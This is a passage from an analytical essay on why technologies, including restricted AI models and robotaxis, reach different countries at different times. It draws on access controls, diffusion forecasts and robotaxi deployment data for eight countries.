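AI companies also limit access. OpenAI cut off Chinese software developers in 2024, and a year later Anthropic barred companies with majority Chinese ownership wherever they operate. Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a capability that existed before most countries could use it. Anthropic had finished the model by April 2026 but kept it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave it to selected organisations so they could repair their software first. All the launch partners Anthropic named were American.

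| Date in 2026 | Who could use the models |
|---|---|
| Early April | About 50 organisations get Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends the programme to about 150 more, in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards |
| 12 June | Nobody can use Fable 5 or its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5 |
| 26 June | Some American organisations regain Mythos 5 |
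| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 10 September | The EU's cybersecurity agency is testing Mythos 5 |

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months. Organisations elsewhere had to wait before they could search their own systems in the same way. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* reports that the June expansion included India, Japan, Germany and France.

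The shutdown on 12 June, by contrast, resulted from a US government order that Anthropic stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using both new models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by disabling the models for everyone. It also disputed the reason for the order, which it understood to be a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, arguing that other public models could find the same minor flaws.

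The order was aimed at foreigners, but it created no gap between countries in the use of Fable 5 because Americans lost access too. It did create one for the restricted models. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the American firms Dragos and Cisco kept Mythos Preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, went without it. Washington lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch". *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (Euronews, 2026) reports that ENISA gained access to Mythos 5 three months later than the selected partners, after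 negotiations between Brussels and the company.

Three months is much shorter than the delays caused by building codes or union contracts, but it may matter more here because attackers can use a flaw as soon as they find it. The gap also hasn't closed for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the current version, Mythos 5.2, is open only to vetted organisations, while the public can use the same underlying model under the name Fable 5.2, with safeguards that block or limit risky requests.

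### When a country can get round a refusal

A country that cannot buy a model may not have to wait for the seller to relent. It can develop its own or use an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run it. Several obstacles on one route add to the delay, but alternative routes shorten it, because the fastest one sets the date. Suppose a firm would wait 36 months for permission to use an American model and 12 for a domestic one. An open-weight model of the same quality will appear in 7 months and take 2 to install. The delay is

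$$\min(36,\ 12,\ 7 + 2) = 9 \text{ months}.$$

If the seller relented after 24 months instead of 36, the delay would not change. But if the firm also needed 20 months to get enough chips to run either the domestic or the open-weight model, the delay would be 20 months. Chip controls and model restrictions therefore reinforce each other.

DeepSeek shows how well open models can substitute for American ones. It trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the 2022 American export rules. In January 2025 it published the weights of R1, a reasoning model built on V3, four months after OpenAI first showed a model of this kind. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. Refusing a country access to American models may therefore delay its use of AI for ordinary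 office work by less than a year.

Restricted cyber models are a harder test of this view. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. If any of those companies publishes its model's weights, restricting access by country will become mostly ineffective.

Physical machines can't be downloaded, so a country that is refused them can close the gap only if another supplier makes them, as happened with Ukraine's drones. The Chinese drone maker DJI suspended sales to Ukraine and Russia in April 2022, and China later tightened its export rules. Ukrainian firms went on to build millions of drones, though with many Chinese parts. These restrictions changed who made the drones more than when the army got them.

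### Whether wartime robots reach civilian life

Ukraine will come out of the war with factories, trained operators and engineers who have repaired robots under fire. The best evidence that some of this carries over to civilian work is on farmland, where Ukrainian crews already clear mines with remote-controlled machines and the state pays farmers' demining costs. But demining is dangerous, so a robot that replaces a person in a minefield can be worth buying even if it is slow and expensive, as it can for the army.

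A remote-controlled robot has no such advantage in most civilian work. A robot that needs its own operator saves little labour, and a shop or safety regulator would not accept a carrier that fails on one trip in three. Software has fewer of these problems. Ukraine added an AI assistant to its government services app in September 2025, during the war.

The history of GPS suggests that moving a technology from military to civilian use can take decades, and that the move does not always favour the country that started it. The American military launched the first GPS satellite in 1978 and deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until May 2000. When it stopped, drivers around the world benefited at the same time as Americans.

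Ukraine will provide a better test when its airspace reopens. Moldova is also poor and has similar farmland, but it has not fought this war. If Ukraine's farms and hospitals then take up drones faster than Moldova's, wartime experience will probably have brought civilian use forward. If they don't, the army's early use of drones will have done little to speed civilian adoption.

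## The view that national gaps will soon shrink

People who expect national gaps to shrink largely accept that skills, laws, wages and war can each delay a machine's arrival in a country by years. They think this history is a poor guide to AI because earlier technologies could not help with their own adoption. People had to redesign factories around the electric motor, but a capable AI system might connect itself to a firm's records, train the staff and draft the permit application.

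The argument has four steps. New AI software can reach every country with an internet connection on the same day. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, then do the integration work that used to take firms years. General-purpose robots fit into workplaces built for people, so owners don't have to rebuild them. Finally, firms and governments adopt quickly because they fear falling behind.

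### Who expects rapid diffusion, and by when

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, calls this the "rapid diffusion" position. It traces part of the position to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued in 2024 that highly capable systems could solve their own deployment problems. Another part comes from a 2023 model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which automating some intellectual work speeds up the automation of the rest. Both writers also describe an "industrial explosion", in which AI and robots build the factories that make more robots.

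The best-known version of this view is the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). In it, a fictional American company has a superhuman AI programmer by March 2027 and, by December, superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than the best people at every intellectual task. The US government, which is racing China, then deploys the superintelligence throughout the military and the rest of government. By mid-2028 economic growth is "stratospheric".

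Three of the people behind these forecasts, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), found in August that AI was progressing at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Their next milestone is the "Automated Coder", an AI that a leading AI company would rather keep than its human programmers. At 75% of the scenario's pace, it would arrive in mid-2027.

They also use a simple formula. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI makes programmers at these companies twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months, and that a 20-fold speed-up would amount to an Automated Coder. The wait in months, $t$, then follows from

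$$1 + (2 - 1)\times 2^{t/5} = 20, \qquad t = 5\log_2 19 \approx 21.$$

That gives about May 2028, close to the mid-2028 median Kokotajlo had already adopted in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). But the starting value is uncertain. Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about fourfold, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. The lowest figure Kokotajlo considers plausible is 1.04, which would delay it to April 2030.

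These dates are weaker evidence about national gaps than they seem. Lifland and colleagues make them conditional on progress "going as fast as is technically feasible", so they don't account for any government decision to slow down. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, thinks such a decision could matter a great deal. In its July 2026 plan, *AI 2040*, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

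AI laboratory leaders tend to make bolder predictions about capability than about diffusion. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in January 2026 that models would match Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years, according to Sarma and colleagues. The next month, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether talk of diffusion was just "cope". His answer, as worded in the notes *Dario Amodei — We Are Near the End of the Exponential*, was that AI spreads "fast but not infinitely fast". His colleagues Jack Clark and Peter McCrory also discuss slower diffusion through the economy in The Transcript Desk's *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*. On this milder view, national gaps would shrink without disappearing.

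### A year of integration work in eleven days

The best evidence that agents can do integration work comes from Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, supervised a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as it moved Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May. Sumner estimates that the job would have taken three engineers a year by hand, during which they could not have fixed bugs or added features, so Bun's developers would never have attempted it.

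Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude agreeing on rules for the translation, then tried them on three files. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel. Whenever one copy wrote code, two others checked it for mistakes. The first full draft took about two days and none of it worked, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. Most of the remaining time went on fixing errors until the new version passed all of Bun's existing tests.

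This matters because old software often delays firms' adoption of AI, much as working steam engines delayed factories' switch to electricity. If a hospital could replace its records system in two weeks, one of the main reasons for the slow spread of medical AI would disappear. Hospitals in countries with few programmers could benefit too.

But Bun was an unusually easy case. Its tests make more than a million checks and work whatever language Bun is written in, so the agents could tell when they had succeeded. Few hospitals or ministries have anything similar. Even with those tests, the new version introduced 19 known faults, which the team has fixed. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and could approve the change alone. A hospital would need its doctors, lawyers and probably a regulator to agree.

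Even at Bun, checking the new code took longer than writing it. Sumner merged the code on 14 May, and Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code began using it on 17 June, when "barely anyone noticed" (Willison, 2026). The 34 days between those dates were about three times as long as the rewrite took.

Wages still matter. The rewrite would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or $55,000 for each engineer-year it replaced. That is cheap where an engineer costs $200,000 a year, but expensive where one costs $20,000. At the lower wage, a firm would pay for the agents only if it valued the time saved or needed engineers it couldn't find. Falling AI prices would reduce the extra cost of using agents there.

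Other evidence on programming has shifted towards the rapid view. Sarma and colleagues cite a trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools from early 2025. According to Lifland and colleagues, a later METR study found a speed-up of 4–20%. METR thinks this is too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. But the programmers in the first trial believed AI had made them 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report.

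### Robots, car factories and the fear of falling behind

A humanoid robot could avoid the rebuilding that delayed the adoption of electric motors, because it can use the stairs, doors and tools that people already use. Sexton's *Are Robots the New Chatbots?* described robotics in 2025 as developing more gradually than chatbots. General-purpose language models have since begun to control humanoids in simulation, so progress in chatbots may now carry over to robots.

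*AI 2027* argues that robot production could expand quickly. According to the summary in TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 Scenario* (2025), the United States went from making no bombers to making one an hour in three years during the Second World War, and a leading AI company could afford to buy Ford for $40 billion and use its factories. The wartime precedent shows that output can grow very quickly, but that growth happened under a government that was at war and would buy every aircraft.

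Growth on that scale would also take time to reach every country. Hyundai's planned American factory could make up to 30,000 robots a year. If world output started there and doubled every year, it would reach 30 million a year after ten years, or after five if it quadrupled every year. Until then robots would be scarce, and makers would sell first to buyers at home or in countries where labour costs most. A robot boom could therefore widen national gaps for several years before it narrowed them.

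Rivalry similarly gives a government a reason to adopt quickly and a reason to keep its best systems from other countries. In the scenario *AI 2027*, AI spreads rapidly within the United States, but gaps between countries are wide. The United States gives its closest allies only limited access to its AI, and other friendly governments are outraged to learn that they have seen only "glimpses of obsolete models". Fear of falling behind has also been a weaker motive than the scenario assumed. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, which Lifland and colleagues judge has not happened.

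### The reply from slow diffusion

Sarma and colleagues describe a "slow diffusion" position, whose holders can accept that AI will soon match people at most intellectual work but still expect regulatory approval, liability, reorganisation and public opposition to delay its use. They also point out that robots and power lines take time to install. The RAND review calls these people "economic skeptics" and notes that they expect economic transformation in the 2040s or later. They argue largely from the slow spread of earlier technologies, as Narayanan and Kapoor do.

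Much of the current evidence is consistent with both views. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, yet a study of Danish workers found almost no effect on the wider labour market by early 2024. Slow diffusion would produce that result, but so would the early years of a technology that later proves as important as electricity. The Danish data also predate agents that can work for days. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the dispute may be hard to settle gradually and may remain open until much more capable systems exist.

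A 2023 survey cited in the review is weaker evidence of deployment delays than it appears. AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for AI that outperforms people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues explain that the second date requires economic deployment as well as capability, which would make the 69-year gap a measure of expected delay. However, respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions, so the gap probably reflects how the questions were worded.

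### What the expert panel forecast

A panel of experts polled between 20 April and 11 May 2026 expected even developing artificial general intelligence to take decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defined it as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour.

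The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. On the same assumption, superforecasters, people with strong records on shorter-term questions, said 2047. Including the experts' 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century would move their even-odds date to roughly the late 2050s.

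These forecasts may already be too slow. The panel made them before the public release of Claude Fable 5. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview while the survey was still open. The median expert expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2028. If the task length keeps doubling about every seven months, as a similar METR measure did from 2019 to 2025, AI will reach eight hours in early 2027.

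But faster progress would not show whether national gaps will shrink. The panel's definition requires someone to sell the system at a reasonable price, but it doesn't require anyone in Romania or Kenya to use it. The slow-diffusion position could therefore be right even if the experts are wrong about the technology by twenty years.

### Whether capability removes the other obstacles

The remaining disagreement is about what happens to the other obstacles once AI can do the integration work. Suppose two countries each work on integration and on the law at the same time, and each can deploy only once it has finished both. The numbers below are invented.

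| | Integration | Law | Delay now | Delay if agents cut integration to six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 4 years | 1 year | 4 years | 1 year |
| Country B | 6 years | 5 years | 6 years | 5 years |

With agents, both countries deploy the technology sooner, but the gap between them grows from two years to four because slow integration had kept the difference in their laws from having its full effect. The gap can shrink only if AI also speeds up the legal process in Country B.

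National gaps might soon shrink. An AI system could prepare the safety evidence that builders of printed houses have struggled to afford. Voters and firms also lose more from delay when the benefit is larger, so they have more reason to complain about it. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the AI lobbies to help its maker get through the bureaucracy. But even with superintelligence advising the government, new medicines in the scenario move through the American drug regulator at a speed that is "unprecedented (but still excruciatingly slow)".

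Greater capability can also create obstacles to deployment. A robot that can do more jobs gives a union more reason to bargain over it, and Hyundai's union did so before any Atlas robot had started work. Most countries had to wait for Mythos Preview because it was good at hacking, whereas a weaker model would have gone on sale everywhere at once.

The view that national gaps will soon shrink is therefore most convincing for software that needs no permit and doesn't threaten anyone with the power to block it, and least convincing for medicines, robots and dangerous AI models.

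### What each side should expect by the end of 2028

People on both sides mostly forecast AI or the economy as a whole, but their arguments imply different things about countries.

| What to watch | If gaps are about to shrink | If gaps will last |
|---|---|---|
| Old software in hospitals and ministries | Replaced within months, even where programmers are scarce | Rewritten quickly, then held up for years by approval and retraining |
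| EU duties for high-risk AI, due in December 2027 | Postponed again, or so easy to meet with AI that launches are not late | AI for hiring and credit reaches EU customers later than others |
| Hyundai's Atlas robots | A firm date for Korean plants within a year of the start in Georgia | No date, because talks with the union continue |
| Economic growth | Well above normal in the leading countries, with others close behind | Close to normal, despite much more capable AI |

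The growth prediction allows for events moving more slowly than in *AI 2027*. At 75% of the scenario's speed, December 2028 corresponds to about January 2028 in the scenario, when superintelligence exists and American output is already growing fast, but the public can't yet use the most advanced system.

A new proof or benchmark record would not support either side, since both can accept rapid technical progress. A slowdown in AI progress would not settle the question either, because people who expect rapid diffusion could say that AI never became capable enough to test their claim. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress will slow, continue or speed up dramatically by 2030.

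A fairer test would use work that agents can already do. Researchers could offer similar firms in Portugal and the Netherlands the same agents for replacing old accounting software, and time each project from its first day until the new software is in routine use. If the Portuguese firms took about as long as the Dutch ones, agents would have made up for much of the difference in skills and management. If the Portuguese firms took years longer, better agents alone would probably not close the gap.

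## Robotaxis as a test of the competing explanations

Robotaxis allow a fairer comparison between countries than chatbots, houses or factory robots do, because a few companies supply most of them and often use the same model in several places. A robotaxi is a taxi with Level 4 automation, which means it drives itself within a defined area or set of conditions and needs no human ready to take over. The Chinese developer Pony AI runs robotaxis made by the carmaker BAIC in both China and Croatia. In China they carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. In Zagreb only invited passengers can ride without a safety driver, according to the company's quarterly results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Because the cars are much the same, the difference must come from the two countries or from the company's plans for them.

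### Eight countries by date

Each lag in the table starts on 8 October 2020, when Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a service without safety drivers to the public in Phoenix, Arizona.

| Country | Legal permission | First public rides with a safety driver | First commercial service without one | Years after Phoenix | Latest fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | March 2018 (Arizona) | September 2016 (Pittsburgh) | October 2020 (Phoenix) | 0 | At least 3,500 |
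| China | August 2022 (city permits) | November 2019 (Guangzhou) | August 2022 (Wuhan, Chongqing) | 1.8 | Roughly 7,000 |
| United Arab Emirates | 2023 (Dubai), 2025 (Abu Dhabi) | Late 2021 (Abu Dhabi) | November 2025 (Abu Dhabi) | 5.1 | Several hundred |
| Croatia | September 2026 (test rides) | April 2026 (Zagreb) | Expected in 2027 | Over 6 | About 10 |
| Japan | April 2023 | August 2018 (Tokyo) | Planned for 2027 | Over 6 | Test cars |
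| United Kingdom | Full rules planned for late 2027 | September 2026 (London) | None | Over 6 | Test cars |
| Germany | July 2021 | 2025 (near Frankfurt) | None | Over 6 | Test cars |
| France | September 2022 (set routes and zones) | None planned in June 2026 | None | Over 6 | None |

Several of these dates apply only to a single city or state. Arizona's governor explicitly allowed cars with nobody inside in 2018, but New York State still required drivers to keep a hand on the wheel in 2025.

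The fleet figures come mostly from the companies and cover different months. In June 2026 Waymo had 3,500 cars and Tesla had 69 registered in Texas, according to Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise*. The Chinese figure of roughly 7,000 is the total for three companies minus the cars they run abroad. AFP's *Europe opening up to self-driving taxis* put Baidu's Apollo Go at about 3,000 cars in June. Pony AI had 2,768 at the end of September, according to 虎嗅网's *小马智行2026年Q3营收2.99亿元创新高，Robotaxi收入同比增长165.4%但盈利未转正* (2026). WeRide's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) gives more than 2,300, with about 600 of them in the Middle East.

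The order changes when robotaxis are counted per person. Of the two leaders, the United States has about 10 robotaxis per million people and China about 5. The Emirates started five years after Phoenix but already have about 27 per million, if only half of WeRide's Middle Eastern cars are there.

None of the European services yet operates commercially without a safety driver. Zagreb's opened on 8 April with staff in the cars. The first rides without them began on 10 September between the Buzin district and the airport, under remote supervision, as Matanović reported in *Zagrebom od danas voze taksiji bez ikoga za volanom* (2026). A month later, Oslobođenje's *Verne u Zagrebu pokreće uslugu potpuno autonomne vožnje, bez vozača u vozilu* (2026) reported that the passengers on these rides would at first be company staff, with the public expected to join in 2027. London's service started on 3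 September with a driver ready to intervene, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026). In Munich, selected Uber customers have been able to ride since November with a safety driver on board, as Dernbach reported in *Robotaxis* (2026), and Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Autonomes Fahren in München* (2026) adds that the rides are free.

The lag, measured from one driverless commercial service to the next, already exceeds six years in all four European countries. That is longer than the five years Demirer estimated.

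### Starting late and stopping early

The three countries with driverless services introduced them about three to four years after their first public rides with a safety driver. London's first public rides came ten years after Pittsburgh's, so most of Britain's lag built up before those rides began. The testing stage may also be getting shorter, because companies now arrive with software that already drives without help elsewhere. In Zagreb, invited passengers were riding without staff on board five months after rides with staff began.

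In August 2018, more than a year before Guangzhou's service, the taxi company Hinomaru Kotsu and the robotics firm ZMP carried paying passengers between two business districts in Tokyo in a robotaxi with a safety driver. But the trial lasted only about two weeks. The transport specialist Hervé de Tréglodé, quoted by AFP, argues that American and Chinese companies pick a neighbourhood, remove the safety driver and open a well-funded commercial service, rather than testing for six months and then stopping.

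Willingness to keep funding a service that loses money seems to matter as much as an early start. Pony AI and WeRide each still lost about 300 million yuan (some $45 million) in the third quarter of 2026, although Pony AI's figure leaves out some costs, such as shares given to staff.

### Countries that changed the law and waited

Countries did not get robotaxis in the order in which they legalised them. Germany would have come second in that order, because its law on autonomous driving took effect in July 2021, a year before Baidu received its permits in Wuhan and Chongqing. It is now more than four years behind China. Japan legalised Level 4 driving in April 2023 and still has no driverless taxis for paying customers, though small carts have carried passengers at walking and jogging speeds along a disused railway line in the town of Eiheiji since May 2023. France has allowed automated transport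 on set routes and in set zones since September 2022. WeRide began running driverless minibuses around a business park near Valence in 2025, but AFP reported in June 2026 that nobody had scheduled a robotaxi trial in France.

These laws set conditions on the use of driverless cars. In Germany, the federal motor transport authority has to approve the vehicle, and a state authority has to approve the area where it will drive. The operator also needs a qualified person who can supervise the car remotely and switch it off. A slow or demanding approval process could therefore explain the delay even though the law came early.

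But there is little sign that finished robotaxis were waiting for approval, as they should have been if approval were the main obstacle. In September 2021 the technology firm Mobileye and the car rental company Sixt announced a robotaxi service in Munich for 2022, which never opened to the public. Euronews' *Les défis des entreprises pour lancer les robotaxis en Europe* (2026) described BMW, Volkswagen and Mercedes as struggling to launch commercial fleets, unlike their Chinese competitors. According to Vimal's *Waymo enters EU market with Munich robotaxi plans* (2026), Waymo turned to Munich, its first market in the European Union, only in August 2026 and started with people driving the cars manually.

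Japan also lost its planned robotaxi supplier. In 2023 Honda, General Motors and GM's robotaxi company Cruise planned to start a driverless service in central Tokyo in early 2026. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after a serious accident in San Francisco the year before, and this ended the Tokyo plan. Waymo now intends to start a service there in 2027 with the taxi company Nihon Kotsu and the ride-hailing app Go (Leggett, *Waymo to launch robotaxi service in Japan in 2027*, 2026). General Motors' decision seems to have delayed driverless service in Tokyo by at least a year, and no change in Japanese law would have prevented that.

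The legal explanation could still be right even if no finished cars were waiting for approval, because companies may have stayed out of Germany expecting approval to be slow. The record of planned launches doesn't rule this out, but the argument is harder to apply to Mobileye and Sixt, which chose Munich because of the new law.

### Where permission still costs time

In China and Abu Dhabi, driverless commercial service began soon after companies received their permits. Baidu received its permits for Wuhan and Chongqing and began driverless commercial rides there in the same month. In Abu Dhabi, WeRide received its permit at the end of October 2025 and opened the service with Uber less than four weeks later. The permit was clearly the last step in these cases, but it may not have caused most of the wait. Regulators often grant a permit only after a company has passed their tests, so most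 of the time may have gone into making the cars good enough to pass.

A requirement to carry a safety driver does more obvious damage, much like a rule of one pilot per drone. The International Energy Agency, in *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), estimates that the driver accounts for over half the cost of an ordinary taxi service. A robotaxi with a safety driver has both that cost and the cost of its sensors, so each extra car adds to the losses. A company under this rule has good reason to run ten cars but little reason to run a thousand. Zagreb's service fits this pattern. Its roughly ten cars completed a little over 5,000 rides in their first six months, or about three rides per car per day, compared with about 20 for Waymo's cars.

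The safety driver is better understood as a normal condition of European test permits, which a national authority can lift, than as the requirement of European regulations that AFP described. German law has provided for driverless operation since 2021, and Croatia cleared the Zagreb rides under its own rules three months after AFP's report.

Each authority can lift restrictions on robotaxis only for its own roads. Popa (2026) explains in *Europe's first truly driverless robotaxi is running in Croatia, on Chinese software* that the only EU-wide approval for fully automated cars is capped at 1,500 cars a year, and that other permissions are valid only in the country that grants them. The cap has no effect yet because Europe has far fewer than 1,500 robotaxis. It would start to matter if Pony AI and its Croatian partner Verne reached their goal of more than 2,000 cars in Europe.

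Spain shows how separate national approvals can add to the delay. In September 2026 WeRide, Uber and the fleet operator AVOMO received Spain's first national licence for Level 4 passenger cars. WeRide formally started mapping Madrid only after that, so a licence three months earlier might have brought the service forward by three months.

The European Union is trying to remove some of this repetition with a "testbed", a simplified procedure that would let companies run tests without seeking approval in each country. Transport ministers were due to endorse it on 8 June 2026. Popa still described permission as national that September, so the testbed cannot have sped up the arrival of robotaxis in Zagreb, London or Munich. It also covers only testing, so a company may still need separate approval in each country before it can charge passengers.

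The clearest evidence for the legal explanation comes from one company, Verne. It designed a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, but its operations director, Filip Cindrić, said in October that the rules needed to put it on the road didn't yet exist. Verne got round this legal obstacle by using BAIC's Arcfox, which has a steering wheel and pedals. The two projects have the same management and the same city, with the same streets and wages. Their funding differs, however, because Croatia's national recovery plan provided money for the two-seater, while private investors pay for the current service.

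### What the driver costs and what the car costs

China was the second country to deploy robotaxis, although the labour-cost explanation predicts that the United States, Germany, Britain and Japan would all deploy them before China. Japan's ageing population should have moved it even further up the order, and Japan was so short of taxi drivers that it loosened its ride-hailing rules in April 2024.

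The price of the car explains part of this. According to the IEA, Waymo's early Jaguars carried 40 sensors and cost more than $100,000 each. Waymo has since reduced the cost to around $70,000, and Baidu announced in 2025 that its RT6 cost under $30,000 to make. A car that makes 20 trips a day for five years completes 36,500 trips. The wages below are invented, and each trip is assumed to take half an hour of a driver's time.

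| | High-wage country | Low-wage country |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's hourly pay | $24 | $4 |
| Driver's pay saved per trip | $12.00 | $2.00 |
| Left after paying for a $70,000 car | $10.08 | $0.08 |
| Left after paying for a $30,000 car | $11.18 | $1.18 |

The company has to pay for remote staff, cleaning, repairs and extra computing out of what is left. With a $70,000 car, this is easy in the high-wage country and impossible in the low-wage one. With a $30,000 car, it might be possible in the low-wage country too. The calculation slightly understates the case for robotaxis, since an ordinary taxi company also has to buy a car. Cheap Chinese cars reduced the effect of wages, without reversing it, enough for other factors to decide which countries deployed first, including the willingness of Chinese cities to grant permits and of investors to cover losses.

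WeRide says its robotaxis in Guangzhou average 21 trips a day and that each now earns more than it costs to run. Pony AI's robotaxis in Guangzhou and Shenzhen also earn more than they cost to run, helped by a 70% fall in the cost of parts for its latest self-driving equipment. Insuring one costs Pony AI about 40% as much as insuring a taxi with a driver. 虎嗅网 notes that the profit on each car does not yet cover head-office research or the cost of starting up in new cities.

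The labour-cost explanation fails to explain the order of the leaders, but wages and fares explain well the order in which these companies choose foreign markets. Pony AI plans to concentrate in Europe on markets with higher fares, and names London and Manchester. More than 90% of WeRide's robotaxi revenue comes from abroad, although most of its cars are in China. Some of that revenue may come from selling cars and technology to local partners, so the figure may overstate the difference in fares, but it shows why a Chinese company would rather put its next car in Abu Dhabi than in a second-tier Chinese city.

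### City centres, suburbs and public transport

De Tréglodé blames Europe's delay on strict safety rules and a strong culture of public transport. Public transport is doubtful as a general explanation, because good trains may reduce the demand for taxis without removing it. Guangzhou and Shenzhen each have more than 500 kilometres of metro and a large robotaxi fleet. London has the Underground and is also one of the world's largest markets for ride-hailing, according to The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London’s narrow streets* (2026).

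Public transport affects robotaxi deployment mainly through politics. Companies want to operate in crowded city centres, while many European politicians want robotaxis in suburbs and villages with poor bus service. Laurence Debrincat of the Paris region's transport authority argued in May 2026 for deploying them in the suburbs. But with fewer riders, each trip has to cover more of the car's price. Over five years, the price of a $70,000 car works out to $1.92 per trip at 20 trips a day and $7.67 at five. A city that allows robotaxis only in its suburbs may therefore get none unless it subsidises them.

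This could be what is happening in France. It has a law, rich customers and a planning commissioner, Clément Beaune, who has complained that Europe is "lagging behind", yet AFP found no trials scheduled. However, no company has publicly blamed the suburban policy, and a company choosing a few European cities might have preferred London, Madrid and Munich to Paris even without that policy.

### Local maps and imported skills

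The view that skills, management and infrastructure determine when a country deploys a technology explains robotaxis poorly. It implies that Germany and Japan, with their carmakers and engineers, would deploy them before the Emirates and Croatia. But a robotaxi company can bring most of these complements with it. Passengers need no training, and nobody has to reorganise an office or rebuild a factory to use the cars. In its foreign projects, WeRide supplies the technology and remote support, and a local partner buys the cars and runs the fleet.

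Robotaxis still have to be adapted to each city. Engineers adapted Pony AI's system to Zagreb by mapping the city's signs, crossings, cycle paths and tram tracks. London's medieval street plan is harder to adapt to, and the IEA lists city-by-city testing and approval among the things that slow expansion. But adapting the system to Zagreb took only months, so this work can't explain a six-year gap. It affects how fast a company expands within a country more than when it first arrives.

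Croatia's dependence on imports also makes it vulnerable to trade restrictions. If the European Union copied the American rule against Chinese vehicle software, Verne would lose the system that drives its cars, and Uber's customers in Munich would lose a service that relies on software from the Chinese company Momenta. Rivalry between the United States and China has so far affected which companies supply a country more than when service starts there. It may have brought Chinese developers to Europe and the Gulf sooner by closing the American market to them.

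### Taxi drivers' opposition

Taxi drivers have the most direct reason to resist robotaxis, and in several cities they have done so. In 2024 a taxi company in Wuhan asked the authorities to limit Baidu's robotaxis, saying they were taking its drivers' work. Baidu kept expanding, and *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) reports that its Apollo Go service had reached 30 cities by October 2026. San Francisco's taxi drivers protested in August 2023, when California was deciding whether to allow paid driverless rides throughout the city at all hours. The state approved the rides, and by 2025 Waymo had overtaken Lyft to become San Francisco's second most-used ride-hailing service.

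Opponents have had more success on the American east coast. In 2025 members of Boston's city council, with support from the Teamsters union, proposed that every self-driving car carry a human safety operator. That would have allowed robotaxis in Boston but given companies no reason to run them. In New York, where the taxi drivers' union also opposes robotaxis, Waymo could test its cars in 2025 only with a specialist at the wheel.

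These disputes explain gaps between American cities better than gaps between countries, because opposition in Boston doesn't change when robotaxi service began in Phoenix. Drivers might have more influence where the whole country follows one set of rules. In June 2015, Parisian taxi drivers blocked roads over UberPop, a service that used unlicensed drivers, and Uber suspended it throughout France within days. Robotaxi companies may remember that protest, but none has yet tried to enter Paris and met a blockade. Companies can also turn a likely opponent into a partner, as Waymo has done with the taxi company Nihon Kotsu in Tokyo.

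### What probably held each country back

In most of these countries, the main obstacle changed over time. The table lists, for each country, the obstacle that probably accounts for most of the wait so far.

| Country | Probable binding constraint | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Making the technology safe enough | High for Phoenix |
| China | Testing and city permits, which finished together | Medium |
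| United Arab Emirates | Waiting for a foreign supplier to finish testing | Medium |
| Japan | Losing one supplier and waiting for another | Medium |
| Germany | No supplier with a car ready for approval | Medium |
| Croatia | Verne's wait for a working system, then testing | Medium |
| United Kingdom | The law, and now testing | Low |
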